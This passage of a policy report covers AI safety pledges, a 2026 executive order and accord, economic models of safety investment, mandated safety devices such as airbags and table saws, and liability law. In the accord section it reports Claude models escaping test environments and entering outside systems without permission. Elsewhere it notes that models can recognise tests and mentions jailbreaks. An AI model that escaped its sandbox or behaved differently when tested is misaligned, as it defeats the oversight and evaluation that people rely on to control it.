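A signed pledge is the strongest voluntary method because it gives the public something specific to hold a company to. In July 2023 the White House announced pledges from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies made eight commitments: to attack their own models to find faults, and let outsiders do the same; share information about risks; protect unreleased weights from theft; reward people who reported flaws; develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images; publish what their models could and couldn't do; study risks to society; and use AI on large social problems.

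Wang and colleagues tested whether the companies had kept these promises. They turned the text into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company on every question, agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their colleagues. The average company score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

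Scores varied widely between promises. Every company published its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. On protecting model weights, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper's results section also gives 22.9%, but 17% fits the individual scores it reports.) This promise mattered most for preventing a thief or foreign government from taking a model and removing its safeguards.

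The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. The Forum publishes technical reports meant partly to help members keep such promises, so its guidance may have raised their scores. But its members are also the largest developers, with the most staff and public attention, so they might have scored well without it.

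A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments. The researchers counted only what companies had published, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. A company may have good reasons for keeping its security arrangements secret. The scores could also be too high, because companies without image or audio models received points for marking content they never produced. The study cannot show whether the pledges changed what companies did, since a company could have taken the same steps without signing.

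Wang and colleagues trace much of this uncertainty to the design of the pledges. The White House created no way to monitor them, and some commitments, such as "protecting children", were too vague to check. They recommend that future pledges state a precise goal and the evidence that would prove success, fit each signatory's business, and allow public verification, for example through a report six months later.

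The pledges that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were easier to check because they required each company to publish a document. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish how they would measure the risks of their most advanced models. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't sufficiently reduce, as the British technology secretary explained in ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. Four more companies joined later. By 2025, twelve companies had published such policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The promise not to deploy is much harder to check, because each company decides for itself when a risk is too high.

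### Executive Order 14409

In 2026 the federal government began to ask for the models themselves. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible order, and an early unsigned draft would have made government review compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware. Trump abandoned a later draft that gave the government 90 days with each model. The order he signed on 2 June, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows up to 30 days. Trump opens it by attributing American leadership to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Section 3 says that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

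According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), the review is meant to start when a developer volunteers a model. The government assesses the model's hacking ability with a secret benchmark, and officials designate it a "covered frontier model" if it is capable enough. The developer then gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer can work with the government to choose those partners, but the order contains no criteria for the choice. The benchmark measures what a model can do, so a developer could complete the review without showing that any particular safeguard works.

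Industry's first reaction was favourable. The Business Software Alliance, which represents large software companies, welcomed the voluntary approach, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026). Anthropic called the order an important step. OpenAI wanted further measures, including compulsory testing of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder attributes this position to both genuine concern and commercial interest, because large companies could afford the testing and cheaper Chinese models might face severe restrictions.

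Critics soon complained that the review was voluntary in name only. De Mooy writes that by August the process had run for eight weeks with no published criteria, defined timelines or legal basis, only government pressure and the companies' likely judgement that resisting would hurt them more than complying. In that time the government had shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for nineteen days, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks, and about 100 organisations had received early access on unpublished terms. In October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and noted that the framework was still not public. A Cato Institute analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware feared that officials could use the choice of trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration.

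The Anthropic shutdown is strong evidence that the government can punish a company, but the government used an export control order, so the shutdown can't show that Executive Order 14409 is itself coercive. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes an attempt to expand voluntary oversight without licensing. The critics' better argument is that a developer that can't safely refuse faces something close to a mandate, without the published rule and right of appeal that would normally come with one. De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable, but she wants public thresholds, automatic permission to release if the review deadline passes, published criteria for early access, written reasons that a company can challenge, and published yearly statistics. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier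 AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues for verifiable evidence over "institutional faith".

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The accord of 29 September 2026 followed a series of accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The six signatories promised four layers of control: monitoring of their models during training and use, an internal checking team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee.

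Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start". Its text is consistent with both views, because it commits the companies to act without laws but includes the view that laws may eventually make sense. Several bills in Congress already propose such laws. Automatic emergency braking in cars also went through a voluntary phase before American regulators wrote a rule.

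On 3 December the administration and the companies set deadlines. The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the outside auditor, and announce a process for internal controls to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 they would have minimum internal standards in place and would "aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance, according to CNA (2026).

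These milestones have dates and name particular bodies, so outsiders should be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, which is more than the 2023 pledges offered. But a company can meet every deadline while its models remain easy to jailbreak, because the signatories have not agreed on how resistant a model must be. The announced milestones also include no promise to publish what the auditors find, so a journalist in February 2027 may be able to confirm that six committees met but not whether any model became safer.

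### Why selling safe products is not enough

Companies might improve their safeguards without a law if unsafe products lost them money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines when this happens, using a mathematical model of one company that provides an AI model and several competing firms that build products on it. The paper's example is travel agencies with AI chatbots. The chatbot makes an agency cheaper to run, but sometimes gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, which damages the agency's reputation or leads to a fine.

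Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training. The provider first decides how much to buy, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies decide how much training to add and then compete for customers. Tsoy assumes that accidents directly harm only the agencies, since it is hard to hold a provider responsible for what its customers do with a model. He reports that making the provider liable gives similar results.

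Suppose the provider trains on *n* examples and an agency adds *k* of its own. Tsoy models the agency's total protection as *k* + *n*^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1 because general examples are less useful than ones from the agency's own business. The provider's training benefits every agency, while an agency's own training benefits only itself. As the provider trains on more examples, the agencies add fewer, and eventually none.

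The provider may underinvest in safety training because the training saves money for every agency, but the provider recovers only part of those savings through higher fees. If the agencies pay by subscription, that part is φ, the provider's bargaining power, measured from 0 to 1. While the agencies are still adding training of their own, the provider buys only φ^(1/(1−ρ)) of the amount that would maximise the industry's total profit, or a quarter of it if φ and ρ are both one half. Fees based on use make the shortfall larger. The agencies would gain as a group by paying the provider to do more, but they don't because each negotiates separately.

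When the agencies add their own safety training, they make up for this shortfall, but each pays separately for work the provider could have done once for all of them. If the provider does all the safety training, no agency makes up for the shortfall, and the chatbots can end up less safe.

Competition has the opposite effect on the agencies. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, and it ignores the rivals' losses when it decides how much to spend. Together the agencies therefore buy more safety training than would maximise their combined profit. If there are enough agencies and their products are similar, they can also buy more than would maximise those profits plus the benefit to consumers. On Tsoy's scale of similarity from 0 to 1, this takes three agencies at 0.8 and eight at 0.5. The extra spending may still be good for the public, because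 Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers.

In this model, the market supplies safety when the company that pays for a failure can prevent it and when customers can easily go elsewhere. But fierce competition also reduces profits, which can leave agencies with less to spend on training. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum never reduces safety training, but one that is too strict can make the agencies abandon AI or drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies raise both training and profits, at public expense. In an earlier model with a single downstream firm, weak rules could backfire, which does not happen in Tsoy's.

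Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophes, but his formulas suggest why firms might do too little about them. The amount of training a firm wants depends on how much accidents cost it. A firm loses a customer if its chatbot insults them, but it bears little of the harm when its model helps a stranger make a weapon. When the formula's learning exponent is 1, a firm wants a tenth as much training if accidents cost it a hundredth as much.

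Market pressure should reduce cheating, since the customer receives the bad work. Some companies have clearly reduced it, but Gray Swan's results range from 0.8% to 62.8%, so even here customers' choices have not yet produced a common level of protection.

### When rivals slow down by themselves

Companies can also lose their own business in a catastrophe, which gives them a selfish reason for restraint. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when that reason is enough to make companies hold back. They wrote soon after Amodei had called for slower development of AI capabilities to let safety research catch up. More than 1,300 computer scientists had also urged the US government to support an international effort to make such a slowdown possible. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies from competition.

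In the paper's model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to improve their AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed pace, slower than full speed, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could at any moment end both firms' profits for ever, and the risk rises or stays level as that firm's capability gets further ahead of safety knowledge. A firm's profit increases with its own capability and decreases with its rival's, but both earn more when both advance equally.

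Suppose the firms start level, with safety knowledge just keeping up. If both race, their profits grow at a rate *a*. If both stay in step with safety knowledge, which improves at a fraction *g* of full speed, their profits grow at *g* × *a*. Racing therefore adds (1 − *g*) × *a* to their growth rate. If racing also carries a steady yearly chance of disaster higher than that, the firms do better together by holding back. For example, if profits would grow by 10% a year in a race and safety knowledge improves at half of full speed, they do better by holding back when the risk is above about 5% a year.

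However, each firm decides for itself, and one that holds back may fall behind its rival. Fudenberg and Koh find that at low risk the firms simply race. At intermediate risk, racing and holding back can both be stable, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. At high risk, only holding back is stable. This is because the danger depends on the most capable AI, so only the leading firm can reduce it by holding back. A firm that is behind hurries to catch up, but when a disaster is likely enough, it is in the leader's own interest to hold back.

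Voluntary agreements therefore have their best chance in the middle range, where a credible pledge could persuade each company that the other will hold back too. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient owners each make restraint more likely. But if risk rises steadily with the gap, companies may still race even when safety research improves almost as fast as AI.

The model probably overstates how easily real companies could cooperate, because it has only two firms, both know exactly how far safety knowledge has advanced, and no newcomer can enter while they wait. In one respect it understates how easily they could cooperate, because its firms care only about their own profits, and firms that also cared about harm to other people would hold back more readily. The model covers how fast companies develop AI, so it can't predict whether they would add a particular safeguard such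 as a misuse classifier.

Restraint is harder when companies can keep their progress secret, and they often use their newest models internally before releasing them. In the version of Fudenberg and Koh's analysis where firms can hide their progress until release, a longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes breaking an agreement more tempting. The auditors that the accord's signatories have promised to hire could shorten that delay by telling the government or the other companies how capable each internal model is. The milestones of 3 December do not include such reports.

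## Compulsory safety devices in other industries

Governments have required safety devices in cars since the 1960s, and later required them, or tried to, for power tools and payments. In the five cases below, the result depended at least as much on the timing and wording of the requirement as on how well the device worked.

### Airbags

In the early 1970s most Americans did not wear seat belts, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wanted cars to protect people who did not buckle up. In 1972 it ordered automatic protection for the front seats of every car built after August 1975. An airbag or a belt that fastened itself would satisfy the rule. In the meantime carmakers could fit ordinary belts with an interlock, and most did. The interlock kept the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up.

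Drivers hated seat-belt interlocks, which could stop a car from starting because of a bag of groceries on the passenger seat. In October 1974, little more than a year after the first of these cars went on sale, Congress barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks. The backlash also weakened support for requiring automatic protection, a rule that successive transport secretaries postponed, suspended and revived.

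NHTSA repealed the requirement for airbags or automatic belts in 1981. It had expected carmakers to put airbags in about 60% of new cars, but they planned to use automatic belts in about 99%, and people could easily detach most of those belts. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled the repeal unlawful, reasoning that if detachable belts were the problem, the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags. The court counted about 60 official notices on the subject by then.

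A 1984 rule phased in automatic protection, starting with 1987 models, and again let companies choose between automatic belts and airbags. Congress ended that choice in 1991 by requiring airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year and in light trucks a year later.

Some early airbags killed people. They had to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30 mph crash, so they inflated with great force. A child or small adult sitting close to one could die in a minor collision. NHTSA attributed more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes. Most of the dead were passengers, and more than 90% of these passengers were infants and children. From 1997 the agency let carmakers fit less forceful airbags. A rule issued in 2000 added tests with dummies of small women and children, and all new cars had to pass these tests by 2006.

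NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags had saved 50,457 lives by 2017, so the mandate did far more good than harm. But engineers designed the airbags around the dummy used in the test, and some people of other sizes were harmed as a result. The seat-belt interlock also shows that a safeguard that annoys every user every day can turn the public against a better one. False refusals could likewise turn people against AI safeguards.

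### Catalytic converters

In the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970, Congress required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxide by the 1976 model year. No carmaker had a production system that could meet these limits. The law did not specify a technology. It allowed fines of up to $10,000 per car and let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grant a one-year delay.

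The leading candidate was the catalytic converter, a metal-coated structure in the exhaust pipe that turns carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel into carbon dioxide and water. Carmakers asked for the delay in 1972 and the EPA refused. In 1973 a federal appeals court told the agency to reconsider, reasoning that wrongly refusing a delay could harm the industry more than one more year of pollution would harm the air. The EPA then granted the delay but set interim limits, which were strict enough in California to bring converters into use there. General Motors fitted converters to its 1975 cars, although it had warned that fitting them across its range risked a business catastrophe.

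Lead ruins the converter, so the EPA also required larger filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from July 1974. Without this second rule, the first would have failed.

Congress and the EPA postponed the original targets several more times. In 1977 Congress delayed the unburnt fuel limit until 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit until 1981, and it relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1 gram per mile. The EPA now says new cars are roughly 99% cleaner than 1970 models for common pollutants, though someone judging the law in 1976 might have called it a failure.

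Setting a target ahead of the technology worked here because engineers already had a promising method, inspectors could measure emissions in grams per mile, and the government could postpone the deadline without abandoning the goal. However, companies that expect a deadline to be postponed have less reason to meet it. Interim limits helped because they kept companies fitting converters while the final deadline moved.

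### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses sensors to detect an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver hasn't. In March 2016, 20 carmakers that made more than 99% of the light vehicles sold in the United States promised to fit it to nearly all of them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by insurers, brokered the pledge. About 90% of the light vehicles built in 2022 had the system, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the rule that followed in 2024. The last group, heavy pickups and vans, reached the goal in 2026, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

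The pledge succeeded partly because it was modest. A system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. The great majority of deaths and injuries that such systems could prevent happen above 25 mph. The pledge also left out pedestrians.

Public comparison then pushed performance further. IIHS added a pedestrian test in 2019 and night-time tests later. In 2024 it replaced its original crash test with a faster one that includes motorcycles and lorry trailers. IIHS reports that many current systems do much better than the pledge requires.

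NHTSA still thought a law was necessary. Two earlier safety features, electronic stability control and rear visibility systems, had reached only about 70% of vehicles while the government promoted them through its car ratings. The agency also doubted that ratings would spread automatic braking for pedestrians as quickly, because that feature protects people outside the car. Like pedestrians, the potential victims of AI misuse don't choose the product.

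Congress had ordered an automatic braking rule in 2021. Under the 2024 version, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake for an imminent collision at higher speeds, up to about 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million, mostly for software. That is $550,000 to $680,000 for each life saved or its equivalent in injuries, while the Department of Transportation values a life at $11.6 million. Carmakers would have until September 2029 to comply, two years longer than the original proposal allowed for most requirements.

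Carmakers objected to the standard itself. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, they petitioned NHTSA in June 2024, and in November it granted some requests but left the rule largely unchanged. Their trade body, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked a federal appeals court to review the rule in January 2025, and the court paused the case the next month so that the new administration could reconsider. The industry says the rule is practically impossible to meet with available technology and would make cars brake erratically, according to a Reuters report on Boursorama, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. Truck drivers have had this problem. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes a truck that jackknifed and nearly crashed into the median on a snowy Michigan highway after its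 automatic brakes came on when they shouldn't have.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the proposal to preliminary tests in which 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light. Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026) reports that safety campaigners called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. In 2024 NHTSA had described the technology as ready for a mandate, partly because many 2019 and 2020 models had repeatedly avoided collisions in its tests. The new results suggest that it overestimated how soon all cars could avoid collisions in harder conditions.

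If the 2024 estimate is right, two more years without the rule could lead to about 700 deaths that it would have prevented. The true figure is probably lower, because NHTSA expected many cars to meet the standard early. Such delays are common. Congress ordered 22 vehicle safety rules between 2012 and 2015, according to a Congressional Research Service count cited by Land Line. By 2022, NHTSA had issued six, all late.

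The pledge put a basic device into nearly every car about ten years before the law will require a good one. A voluntary pledge can therefore work well for a government that wants wide adoption quickly, as long as the government doesn't assume the pledge sets a high standard.

### Finger-saving table saws

Since 2004 Americans have been able to buy a table saw that detects when a finger touches the blade and stops the blade within a few milliseconds, usually leaving a small cut instead of an amputation. Stephen Gass and others associated with the saw's maker, SawStop, petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) in April 2003 to require such protection on all table saws.

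The commission took eight years to open formal proceedings and fourteen to propose a rule. The last version, the Federal Register's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), limited the cut to 3.5 millimetres in a test probe that stood in for a finger and moved towards the blade at one metre per second. It did not specify how saws should meet this limit. The commission's staff had measured cuts of 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres on a SawStop saw and 1.8 to 2.5 on a competing one from Bosch.

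The industry had tried a voluntary standard, which from 2010 required better blade guards. Emergency departments treated about 30,100 blade injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021, with no significant trend over the period. Many users take the guard off to see the cut or to make cuts that it blocks. The manufacturers' trade group analysed 299 accidents and found that 35% involved saws that came with the new guards, and that more than half of those users had removed them. The group argued that the guards were working. The commission's study of 2017 injuries also found a much lower risk on saws that had them, but the commission gave more weight to the lack of a decline in injuries from 2010 to 2021. Proposals to add finger detection to the voluntary standard failed in ballots in 2015 and 2016.

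The commission's figures strongly supported a law. It estimated that the rule would prevent or reduce 49,176 injuries a year and bring annual net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion. The benefits would substantially exceed the costs even if the rule were only 70% effective. But in a letter to SawStop, CPSC (2023) said its staff believed the rule could add more than $1,000 to the price of a saw. Small bench saws make up about 79% of the market, and the cheapest sell for $129.

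Much of the opposition concerned patents. In 2017, after a complaint from SawStop, the US International Trade Commission barred Bosch from importing its own saw. Felder, the only other firm the CPSC knew of with a working system, offered it on its most expensive sliding saw. The CPSC replied that a rule specifying only the required result would encourage new inventions, and it proposed giving manufacturers three years to comply. The agency had no legal power to license patents or control prices.

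In February 2024, SawStop offered to give up one patent once a proposed safety rule took effect (Occupational Health & Safety, *SawStop to Dedicate Patent to Public Amid Proposed Safety Rule*, 2024). Two commissioners played down the offer in May, pointing out that the company owned more than 100 patents and had just sued Felder over three others (*Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak*, 2024). Lawmakers from both parties objected that one manufacturer owned the technology (Carrier Management, 2025).

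In August 2025, under the next administration and with Feldman as acting chairman, the commission announced that it was withdrawing the rule (CPSC, 2025). Feldman objected to rules that reduce consumer choice or give foreign competitors an unfair advantage. (SawStop's parent company is German.) The head of the Federal Trade Commission, Ferguson (2025), supported the decision and called SawStop the sole patent holder. His description overlooks the systems that Bosch and Felder had built, but SawStop's lawsuits had made it nearly accurate for American buyers. The National Consumers League replied in *NCL Blasts FTC for Undermining Table Saw Safety Standards* that the technology prevents 70% to 90% of injuries and that manufacturers continue to resist a mandate. The formal notice, CPSC's *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions* (2025), took effect in late September, 22 years after the petition.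 Any future attempt must begin with a new proposal.

The proposed rule did not require a particular method, but a manufacturer that tried an alternative risked a lawsuit. A government considering a safeguard that one company controls needs the legal power to settle the licence terms, and needs to settle them before it proposes the requirement. The same would apply if a single AI developer held the patents on the only practical way to meet a safety target.

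### Strong customer authentication

The European Union's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, requires banks and other payment companies to check that the person paying is the account holder. The customer must supply at least two of three kinds of evidence: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For online payments, the approval code works for only one amount and one recipient, so a thief who intercepts it can't use it to pay someone else.

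The rule applied from 14 September 2019, but many online shops were not ready. The European Banking Authority let national regulators delay enforcing it for online card payments until the end of 2020.

According to the European Central Bank (ECB), fraud fell from 0.036% of the value of card payments in 2019 to 0.028% in 2021, the lowest it had recorded. The EU's rule requiring strong customer authentication, a two-factor identity check, may not explain the whole drop, because the pandemic changed how people shopped in the same period. A 2024 joint report by the ECB and the European Banking Authority provides better evidence. It found less fraud in card payments that went through the check than in those that didn't. The fraud rate was also about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the rule may not apply. Some of that fraud is displaced from payments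 that require the check, because criminals look for payments that skip it.

Criminals also changed their methods. Those who can't pass the check can persuade the account holder to pass it, for instance by posing as the bank's security department. The check then works as designed, but the customer still loses the money. The Banking Authority warned in 2024 that this kind of fraud was growing and called for further measures.

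The cost in abandoned purchases is much less certain, because fraud statistics don't include them. Before the rule took effect, the research firm 451 Research forecast that European businesses could lose €57 billion in the first year. It did the study for Stripe, a payments company that sells software to help shops comply.

Regulators kept the requirement but reduced the burden by exempting many payments below €30 and letting companies earn further exemptions. A payment company can skip the check on a card payment of up to €100 that looks low-risk if the company's fraud rate for such payments is at most 0.13%. For payments of up to €500, the rate must be at most 0.01%. Companies that prevent fraud in other ways can offer an easier checkout, but they lose that advantage if their fraud rate rises above the limit.

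### What the successful rules had in common

Airbags, catalytic converters and payment checks all reduced the harm they targeted, and officials could measure each harm before and after. The rules also changed in response to the measurements. NHTSA added new crash-test dummies, Congress moved the emissions dates, and payment companies had to keep their fraud rates low to keep their exemptions.

In all three cases, companies could also get the technology. Several manufacturers made airbags and converters, and banks could choose among many ways to check a customer's identity. The saw rule had better evidence of benefit than most safety rules, but it failed because buyers and politicians expected one firm to collect the profits.

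Being ready in advance mattered less than might be expected. Catalytic converters were not ready in 1970, and many online shops were not ready for payment checks in 2019. A credible method, a deadline that officials could move, and useful interim requirements for companies helped. Officials can also move the deadline for the emergency braking rule, but carmakers have no interim legal standard to meet before 2031.

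### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Airbags, emergency braking and finger-saving saws protect people against accidents, and catalytic converters reduce pollution. Road hazards don't adapt to a car's brakes, but someone who wants a weapon recipe may try a thousand phrasings to get past an AI safeguard. Payment checks are the closest comparison because thieves adapt to them, and these checks reduced fraud without eliminating it. But a bank can see the money leave and hear from the victim, while a developer may never find out that its misuse classifier missed a dangerous conversation.

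In 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of programming about 480,000 diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleanly only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. An AI model can also recognise a test, and may do so without anyone having programmed it to.

Many saw owners take off the guard even though they risk their own fingers. Someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model to attack others puts the risk on the victims, so a regulator should expect more people to remove AI safeguards than the saw figures suggest.

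The injuries in these cases were also common enough to count. The CPSC could put a dollar value on its saw rule because emergency departments see about 30,000 saw injuries a year. No comparable record exists for AI-assisted biological attacks, so a government would have to justify a safeguard against them by argument and testing, and could not easily tell afterwards whether it had worked. Frequent harms such as fraud are more comparable to these cases.

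Cars change more slowly than AI models. NHTSA first gave carmakers five years to meet the braking rule and now proposes seven. Anthropic rewrote the rules of its biology classifier within two months, so a detailed AI standard with a seven-year deadline would apply to models that nobody has yet designed. But speed also makes some mistakes easier to correct. A bad airbag stayed in a car until someone replaced it or scrapped the car, while a company that runs its model on its own servers can change a faulty safeguard for every user at once. Nobody can do that for open-weight models that people have already downloaded, just as nobody can for old table saws.

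## Deciding whether a mandate is justified

NHTSA could defend its automatic braking rule on the grounds that it would save at least 362 lives a year for $354 million. A legislature considering an AI safeguard seldom has such figures, but it must still decide whether making every company adopt the safeguard would do enough good to be worth the cost. No regulator has published a standard test for this, but the economics of accidents and the history of older safety rules suggest seven conditions for a mandate. If a safeguard clearly fails one of them, a government will usually do better to promote it or make it normal practice.

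### Seven conditions

The harm a mandate would prevent should be serious, and it should fall mostly on people other than the developer and its customers, because market pressure does little to protect them. Severity matters because every law costs money to write, enforce and obey, and preventing a small harm may not be worth the expense.

The safeguard has to work, including against people who keep trying, or the law will impose its full cost for little protection.

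For a mandate to be justified, there should be a lasting adoption gap, meaning that without a law, some of the relevant AI use would still lack the safeguard in the years when the law would apply. If every important developer is about to add the safeguard anyway, a statute that takes three years to pass and come into force will change little. The gap in resistance to misuse does not seem to be closing by itself, since FAR.AI found that some leading developers had not adopted defences their rivals already used.

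Lawmakers should require a safeguard only if lawsuits would not achieve the same result, since a developer that expects to pay for the damage already has a reason to adopt the safeguard.

Officials must be able to check compliance, or the law will restrain only the companies that would have behaved well without it. Outsiders can test a misuse classifier by attacking it, but they can't tell whether a company protects its unreleased weights from thieves. A law on this would need to give inspectors access.

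The benefits of a mandate should exceed its costs. A developer's accounts include the computing that a safeguard uses, but not the afternoon a biologist loses when a classifier blocks a harmless question. Regulators have to look for losses like the biologist's, which may be larger than the costs in the accounts.

Finally, a mandate should not push much misuse to models it doesn't cover. If people can get the same help from one of those models, the law moves the harm somewhere else. How many will switch depends on how good the best uncovered model is and how hard it is to use. Some of this shift is tolerable, because an attacker who has to settle for a much weaker model gets less help.

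### Whether lawsuits could do the job

Liability applies only to risks that turn into harm, so it is less likely than regulation to burden companies over dangers that never materialise. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) makes this argument about companies that adapt other companies' models. American courts already hear AI cases. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) reports that seven families sued frontier developers in November 2025, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* describes a study of 559 federal court opinions involving AI, in which judges relied mainly on existing legal doctrines.

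The standard account of when liability is enough is Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983). It identifies four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it would face a suit, and what liability and regulation each cost to run.

A developer knows its own model better than a regulator does. This usually favours liability over a mandate, because the threat of a lawsuit leaves the developer free to choose precautions that suit the model. But the government knows more about some threats. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal legislation, points to the government's access to classified intelligence and its expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defence, which no company can replicate.

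The case for regulation is stronger when a company could cause damage worth more than everything it owns. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. It has little reason to spend money preventing losses it could not pay for, because others would bear them.

Lawsuits are also unlikely after misuse. After an engineered epidemic, victims would have to trace the pathogen to a person, the person to a chatbot, and the chatbot's answer to a failure that a careful developer would have avoided. Current American law generally requires victims to prove negligence, according to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. A developer might also argue that a user who jailbroke the model broke the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) would allow this defence only when the jailbreak was sophisticated, so that a company with weak safeguards could not rely on it.

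Liability normally costs less to administer than a mandate, because courts act only after someone has suffered harm, while inspectors visit every company, including the many that would never have hurt anyone. The difference is smaller for frontier AI because there are so few developers to inspect, roughly five according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

In a companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, worked out how these factors interact. Suppose a company spends *x* on care, and an accident costing *h* happens with probability *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. Society is best off when *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h* is as small as possible. A company that has only lawsuits to fear will instead minimise

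*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where *q* is the chance of a suit if harm occurs and *y* is the company's assets. The last term is the smaller of the harm and the assets, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose, with invented figures, that the harm would be $100 billion, the company owns $20 billion, and there is an even chance of a suit. The company will take as much care as if the harm were only $10 billion.

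In Shavell's model, the regulator knows how potential harm varies across the industry but not how much harm any one company could do, so it sets one standard, suited to the average company. Companies that pose little danger then have to spend too much on safety, and the most dangerous ones spend too little. Regulation therefore works better than liability when suits are unlikely, companies couldn't pay for the harm they cause, or companies pose similar risks. Liability works better when none of these is true.

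Often the best choice is to combine a legal minimum standard with liability for harm. The more dangerous companies then do more than the minimum because they fear lawsuits, so the minimum can be lower than it would have to be without liability. But when lawsuits are very unlikely, or companies' assets are very small compared with the harm they could cause, no company goes beyond the minimum, and it has to be as strict as it would be with no liability.

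For AI, this suggests that courts can deal with bad advice, defamation and many injuries to users, where there is a known victim and a loss the developer can afford. They are a poor defence against mass-casualty misuse. Shavell's analysis also suggests that obeying a safeguard law should not protect a company from lawsuits, because the threat of a lawsuit pushes riskier companies to do more than the law requires.

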